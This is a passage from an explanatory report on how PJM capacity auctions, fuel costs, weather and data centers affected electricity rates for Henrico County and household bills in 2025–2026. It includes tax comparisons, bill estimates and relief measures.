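The contract mostly supports the officials. Data centers have helped raise capacity prices, and their demand can also raise the price of the electricity Dominion buys from PJM, which is part of the fuel charge. But gas prices and the weather explain much of the rest. Because the negotiated increase covers all of VEPGA's members, Henrico would have faced the same rates if the data centers had been built in another county in Dominion's territory.

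### What data centers pay the county

Henrico collects taxes from its data centers, unlike other VEPGA members that pay the same higher rates. Gault counts 37 data centers in the county, while the Henrico Citizen counts at least 16. The counts may differ because one covers individual buildings and the other whole sites.

Most of the local tax on a data center falls on its computer equipment. In 2017 Henrico County cut the rate on that equipment from $3.50 to $0.40 per $100 of assessed value to attract data centers, according to Ashley in *Virginia Priced the Same Data Center 11 Ways*, a local newsletter. In April 2025 the county's board raised the rate to $2.60, which the county expected to bring in another $13.6 million a year. If that estimate assumed the same amount of equipment, the equipment tax would bring in about $16 million a year in total.

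The extra revenue alone is more than two and a half times the $5 million increase in the county's electricity costs. But the county doesn't automatically use it for power bills. In 2024 Vithoulkas told finance officials to leave expected new data center revenue out of the regular budget so the board could spend it on special projects, according to Henrico Citizen's *Vithoulkas*. The higher tax in 2025 also helped pay for tax relief for residents.

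One of the special projects is a housing fund for first-time buyers. Axios' *Henrico's $60M plan to transform affordable housing* (2024) reports that a trust keeps the land while the buyer pays only for the house, which the county expected could make homes up to 30% cheaper. By August 2026 the county had approved 472 homes and buyers had completed 85 purchases, according to Henrico Citizen's *As Va. officials weigh data center pushback, report details industry’s public service*.

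Neighboring Chesterfield County belongs to VEPGA too, but it taxes data center equipment at only $0.24 per $100. Ashley reports that the county has promised two developers it will keep that rate for 30 years. Chesterfield could therefore get much less money from a similar data center while facing the same increase in electricity rates.

Henrico County's *Notice of Proposed Real Property Tax Increase* (2026) lists a tax rate of $0.30 per $100 for manufacturers' machinery, about a ninth of the rate for data center equipment. The tax on $10 million of machinery is $230,000 a year less than on data center equipment of the same value.

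### Direct and indirect exposure to the auction

A factory with its own supply contract is the most directly exposed to PJM's price, but it also has the most control over what it pays. For a customer on regulated or negotiated rates, the auction price is only one of many costs included in the rate, and it often takes effect after a delay.

| | Factory in Ohio or Pennsylvania with a competing supplier | Business in Virginia on Dominion's regulated rates | Henrico County |
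|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rate | The factory and its supplier | State Corporation Commission | VEPGA and Dominion |
| How capacity costs arrive | As a separate charge or within a fixed price | Within regulated rates | Within negotiated base rates |
| When the July 2026 price matters | From June 2028, or at the next contract renewal | From 2028, if the commission includes it in rates | Mainly in the contract that starts in July 2028 |
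| Main way to reduce the cost | Use less in the five peak hours | Use less power, or oppose the increase before the commission | Use less power, or negotiate a better contract |

Burr and Lord write that Dominion wants to spread about $1.2 billion in unpaid fuel costs for its regulated customers over 7 to 10 years, with interest. Those customers would see a smaller increase now but pay more in the end. VEPGA's members will pay their unpaid fuel costs much sooner but without interest.

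The 24.9% increase applies to public bodies, not homes, but residents may still pay part of it if their county or city raises taxes to cover its electricity, according to The Connection's *Virginia School Divisions, Municipalities Face 25% Electric Bill Spike* (2026). Henrico has kept its tax rates unchanged for 2026/27 and is looking for savings instead.

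## Household electricity bills

US households paid record electricity bills in the summer of 2026. Earlier capacity auctions had raised bills in PJM's region, but the July 2026 auction had not yet affected them, because its price applies only from June 2028. By a rough calculation, the capacity part of a typical household's monthly bill rose from about $2 to $16 in June 2025, and will be about $18 once the July 2026 price applies. Fuel costs and hot weather explain much of the rest of the increase.

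### How high bills went

The Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, expects households to pay an average of 18.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2026, up from 17.2 cents in 2025 and 16.5 cents in 2024, according to the November edition of its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). It forecasts 18.7 cents for 2027.

EIA's May 2026 *Short-Term Energy Outlook* forecasts an average bill of $197 a month for June to August 2026, 6% more than in summer 2025 and 33% more than in summer 2021, when the average was $148.

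Actual bills were probably higher than EIA forecast. EIA had expected the average household to use 1.7% more electricity than in the previous summer, but its *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) shows that total residential use in August rose 7.9% from a year earlier. The average price rose 3.4%, to 18.16 cents per kilowatt-hour. Together, these increases raised household spending on electricity by nearly 12%. Utility Dive reported a closer forecast from the National Energy Assistance Directors Association (NEADA), which represents the state officials who run bill assistance programs. NEADA expected summer bills to rise by 10.5%.

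By another measure, the average bill reached a record $217 in July 2026, according to Heatmap's *Electricity Bills Were Higher Than Ever in July* (2026). But that was only $2, or less than 1%, more than in July 2025, so it was not a record after adjusting for inflation.

EIA's figure for the whole summer, $197, is more likely to be a record after adjusting for inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 18% between the summers of 2021 and 2025, much less than the 33% increase in bills over five years. The next-highest bill after adjustment was in 2022, when the summer average was $170, or about $185 in 2025 money. Inflation over the past year would have had to exceed 6% for that bill to match $197. However, the price per kilowatt-hour was higher in 1985, when households paid about 7.4 cents, or roughly 22 cents in 2025 money.

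### PJM states and the rest of the country

EIA's regions don't match PJM's borders. The Middle Atlantic includes New York, which has its own grid operator, and the South Atlantic runs from Delaware to Florida. With that caution, this is how summer prices and monthly bills changed between 2021 and EIA's forecast for 2026:

| Region | Price in 2026 (cents per kilowatt-hour) | Change in price since 2021 | Monthly bill in 2026 | Change in bill since 2021 |
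|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18.27 | +32% | $197 | +33% |
| Middle Atlantic (partly PJM) | 25.30 | +51% | $214 | +49% |
| South Atlantic (partly PJM) | 16.54 | +35% | $213 | +37% |
| East North Central (partly PJM) | 19.31 | +36% | $176 | +31% |
| New England | 29.16 | +39% | $211 | +42% |
| Pacific | 26.25 | +37% | $173 | +23% |
| West South Central, including Texas | 14.86 | +27% | $225 | +37% |

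Only the Middle Atlantic stands out over five years. The difference between PJM states and the rest of the country became much clearer after the higher capacity price took effect in June 2025. In November 2025, the average price for all types of customers was 25.9% higher than a year earlier in Washington, DC, 20.3% higher in Pennsylvania and 18.6% higher in Ohio, compared with 6.8% nationally, Utility Dive reported. In February 2026, the increase was 26.3% in Virginia, 21.9% in Ohio and 19.5% in Pennsylvania, compared with 9% nationally, according to Facilities Dive (2026).

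The gap is smaller in annual bills because households paid the old capacity price for the first five months of 2025. The Joint Economic Committee of Congress calculated that the average Pennsylvania household paid $1,910 that year, 9.8% more than in 2024. Bills rose by 7.3% in Virginia, 5.4% in West Virginia and 5.8% nationally. Capacity prices are not the only reason bills rise, since some of the largest increases, such as 14.5% in Tennessee and 13.2% in Washington state, were entirely or mostly outside PJM.

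### What a bill pays for

A household bill combines several costs:

- **Energy** is the electricity itself, including the fuel that power plants burn.
- **Capacity** is part of the generation or supply charge on most bills.
- **Transmission** is the high-voltage network.
- **Distribution** is the local lines, transformers and meters.
- **Taxes and state programs** vary by location.

PJM's market monitor tracks the first three. Wholesale power cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge*. Monitoring Analytics (2026) attributed 63.5% of the 2026 figure to energy, 17.1% to capacity and 17.4% to transmission. For a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, close to the national average, the costs come to:

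| Monthly wholesale cost of 900 kilowatt-hours | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $44 | $65 | +$21 |
| Capacity | $6 | $18 | +$12 |
| Transmission | $17 | $18 | +$1 |
| Other | $1.50 | $2 | +$0.50 |
| Total | $68.50 | $103 | +$34.50 |

At a retail price of 19 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what households in Delaware pay, the same household's bill would be $171, leaving about $68 for distribution, taxes, state programs and the supplier's own costs. This split is approximate because most households pay rates that change more slowly than wholesale prices, so not all of their bills rose by $34.50.

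### Estimating the capacity part

The July auction's total of $16.4 billion allows a similar estimate for 2028/29. Monitoring Analytics (2025) reported that PJM's region used 735,588 gigawatt-hours from January to November 2025. Adding an estimated 75,000 or so for December gives a yearly total of roughly 810,000 gigawatt-hours, or 810 billion kilowatt-hours.

$16.4 billion ÷ 810 billion kilowatt-hours ≈ 2 cents per kilowatt-hour

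A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $18 a month for capacity, or $219 a year. That is a little under 11% of a $171 monthly bill. The estimate is close to the market monitor's figure of $18 for the first half of 2026, as expected, because the price of capacity has changed fairly little since June 2025.

One weakness of this method is that it divides the auction's cost among all the electricity used in the region, including by customers of self-supplying utilities that don't pay the auction price. These utilities provided about 7% of the region's capacity for 2028/29. Leaving out the same share of electricity raises the estimate to nearly $20.

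The method also assigns the same capacity cost to every kilowatt-hour, although PJM charges suppliers for their customers' demand at the peak. At the July price, a household that draws 3 kilowatts during the peak hours, perhaps because it runs an air conditioner, accounts for about $28 a month in capacity charges, compared with about $9 for one that draws 1 kilowatt. Because most suppliers charge households by the kilowatt-hour, the second household helps pay the first household's capacity charges.

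The $18 figure is probably too high for a household served by Dominion, because income from the utility's own plants offsets part of the cost.

For the earlier 2026/27 auction, PJM (2025) expected "some customers' bills" to rise by 1.5% to 5%. The method above gives an average increase of only $1.60 a month, or about 1%, because the average includes zones where the capacity price fell. It fell in Dominion's zone and around Baltimore, where it had been well above $400 per megawatt-day, and rose by 22% everywhere else. That rise adds about $3, or 2%, to the monthly bill, which is within PJM's range.

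New Jersey's Board of Public Utilities announced that household bills would rise by about 17% to 20% from June 2025. The method gives an increase of about $14 a month, or 9% of a typical bill at the time, for the same change in capacity price. The New Jersey rates also cover energy and the supplier's risk, and capacity costs more per kilowatt-hour for households whose use is concentrated on hot afternoons.

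### From an auction to a bill

PJM starts charging suppliers for capacity when the delivery year begins, which was about ten months after the July 2024 auction and will be nearly two years after the July 2026 auction.

| Auction | Price applies from | Total charges | Capacity in a 900-kilowatt-hour monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | June 2024 | $2.2 billion | $2.40 |
| July 2024 | June 2025 | $14.7 billion | $16.30 |
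| July 2025 | June 2026 | $16.1 billion | $17.90 |
| December 2025 | June 2027 | $16.4 billion | $18.20 |
| July 2026 | June 2028 | $16.4 billion | $18.20 |

The last column uses the same 810 billion kilowatt-hours for every year, so it shows the effect of the auctions alone. Nearly all of the increase came in June 2025, and wholesale data confirm that timing. Capacity cost more than transmission in every month from June to December 2025, for the first time since 2019, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026).

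Households may not notice a new price right away. Some have fixed-price contracts. Utilities that buy power for customers who don't use a competing supplier often sign overlapping contracts lasting two or three years, so only part of the supply is repriced each year. A utility that owns power plants may have to wait for its regulator to set new rates before it can pass on the change. Some of the June 2025 price jump could therefore still have been reaching bills in summer 2026.

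The July auction also gave suppliers no reason to charge households more for new fixed-price contracts, because the capacity price for 2028/29 is slightly lower than the price for 2027/28.

### Why the 2026 bills were so high

Compared with summer 2024, capacity costs added about $15.50 a month to a typical household's bill in PJM's region in 2026. Compared with summer 2025, they added less than $2 on average, or about $3 in zones where the capacity price rose. Capacity had already made bills much higher by 2025, but other factors are needed to explain the record bills of 2026.

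Hot weather was one reason electricity spending rose in August. About 70% of the national increase came from higher use and 30% from higher prices. Demand for cooling was higher than a year earlier in 45 states. In Maryland, EIA's measure of hot weather rose by 72% and electricity sales to all customers rose by 12.8%.

Fuel contributed more than capacity to the rise in the wholesale price. Energy accounts for $21 of the $34.50 increase in the wholesale table, and capacity for $12. Much of the increase came in January 2026, when the average wholesale price was $193.49 per megawatt-hour, more than twice the $92.97 of a year earlier, according to Monitoring Analytics (2026). The region's power cost about $8 billion more that month than in January 2025, roughly half of the increase for the first half of the year.

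Households often pay for such a winter later. Dominion's customers began paying a higher fuel charge in July 2026, partly to cover the winter's gas prices. Heatmap reported that the charge came to around $53 on that month's bill, $12 more than a year earlier. Dominion's total generation charges rose by $31, to $155, and the average bill was $259. Gas for power plants cost 9% less in the second and third quarters of 2026 than a year earlier, and EIA expects a further drop in 2027. These declines should eventually ease bills.

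In Delaware, where the average July bill was a record $216, Delmarva Power's supply charge rose by nearly 20%. If supply makes up half the bill, the increase is about $18 a month, and the new capacity price accounts for only about $4 of it.

Ohio's state survey calculates bills for a household using an average amount of power, which removes much of the effect of weather. July bills in the survey were 12% higher than in 2025 and 62% higher than in 2015. Zuckerman (2026), in *Electric bills hit new highs across Ohio, state data shows*, reported records of $189 in Cleveland, $188 in Dayton and $184 in Akron. A 12% increase on such bills is about $20, so the 2026/27 auction can account for only a small part of it.

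Spending on local grids raises electricity prices across the country. Utilities replace old equipment, repair storm damage and strengthen lines against future storms, then ask regulators to let them recover the cost from customers. Over the past five years, regulators approved 64% of the money utilities requested, according to *Retail electric rate increases outpace inflation with prices set to rise higher* (Martucci, 2026). These price increases tend to last because customers pay for a new substation over decades, while a fuel charge can fall within a year.

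So far, data centers have added to household bills mainly through capacity prices. The market monitor estimates that they account for 9% of the wholesale price from January through July 2026, which comes to about $9 a month for this household.

### When more demand lowers rates

Growing demand doesn't always raise bills. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) found that states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have more favorable price trends than states where it stagnated. The usual explanation is that utilities spread the fixed costs of their networks over more electricity.

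Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it must recover 10 cents of those costs from each kilowatt-hour. If a data center adds 1 billion kilowatt-hours and the utility needs no new equipment, that amount falls to 9.1 cents. If serving the data center costs another $150 million a year, it rises to 10.5 cents. Other customers benefit only if the data center adds less than $100 million a year in costs, or pays the difference itself.

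That condition is hard to meet once a region runs out of spare capacity. New plants and lines often cost more than the old ones, and in PJM's auction a little extra demand can raise the price of all the capacity that customers already use. The period that Wiser and colleagues studied ended before the jump in capacity prices reached household bills in June 2025. Their result is good evidence about a grid with spare capacity, but not about PJM since then.

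According to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University, data centers take less time to build than power plants and transmission lines, and without better coordination, other customers could bear the cost.

### Transmission lines for data centers

Howland reported that ratepayer advocates from five states complained to FERC on 17 July 2026 about its June order on large loads. They were concerned about who pays for the network upgrades that data centers require.

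Some households' bills could depend heavily on who pays for grid upgrades. If a group of upgrades costs $120 million a year, spreading the cost over the whole region adds only about 13 cents a month to a bill for 900 kilowatt-hours. Charging it all to customers in a single zone with a tenth of the region's demand adds about $1.30 a month, and charging it to the data centers adds nothing. PJM already spreads half the cost of its largest regional lines across all zones according to peak demand, so households can pay for lines built mainly to serve data centers in another state.

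Transmission accounts for little of the recent increase, since its cost per megawatt-hour rose by only 5.6% in the first half of 2026. The advocates are mostly concerned about future costs, because customers usually start paying for a line when it enters service and continue for decades, even if the data center closes. Sharing some of the cost is reasonable where a line also helps other customers, but the split should be decided before the line is in use.

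### Bill credits and other relief

Some bill relief helps households through the hottest months but saves them nothing overall, because they repay it later. New Jersey's utilities gave households a $30 credit in both July and August 2025, then recovered the $60 through a $10 charge in each of the next six months.

Credits from public funds reduce what households pay. New Jersey gave each household $100 in the autumn of 2025, and Maryland paid an average of about $80 in two installments. The jump in capacity prices added roughly $167 to a typical household's costs over its first year. The credits covered a good part of that increase, but the higher price continued after the credits ended.

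The price collar has probably done more to hold down bills. Katie Blume of the advocacy coalition Clean Power PA said it had saved customers nearly $13 billion over two auctions, Jessop reports in *Future regional power supply down, but not out*. For a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month, that is about $7 a month. Based on PJM's simulation of the July auction, the collar will save the same household nearly $15 a month in 2028/29, though some of these savings could be lost later if low prices discourage companies from building new plants.

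Poorer households get assistance mainly from the federal Low Income Home Energy Assistance Program (LIHEAP). NEADA (2026) called for $7 billion in funding because of forecasts of a very hot summer. The program lowers recipients' bills but does not change electricity rates.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, proposed a larger package in May 2026 that combines immediate relief with investment in the grid. *A Plan for American Electricity Affordability* (Hughes, 2026) estimated that the package would save around $900 per household over four years. That is about $19 a month, slightly more than the capacity part of a typical PJM bill.
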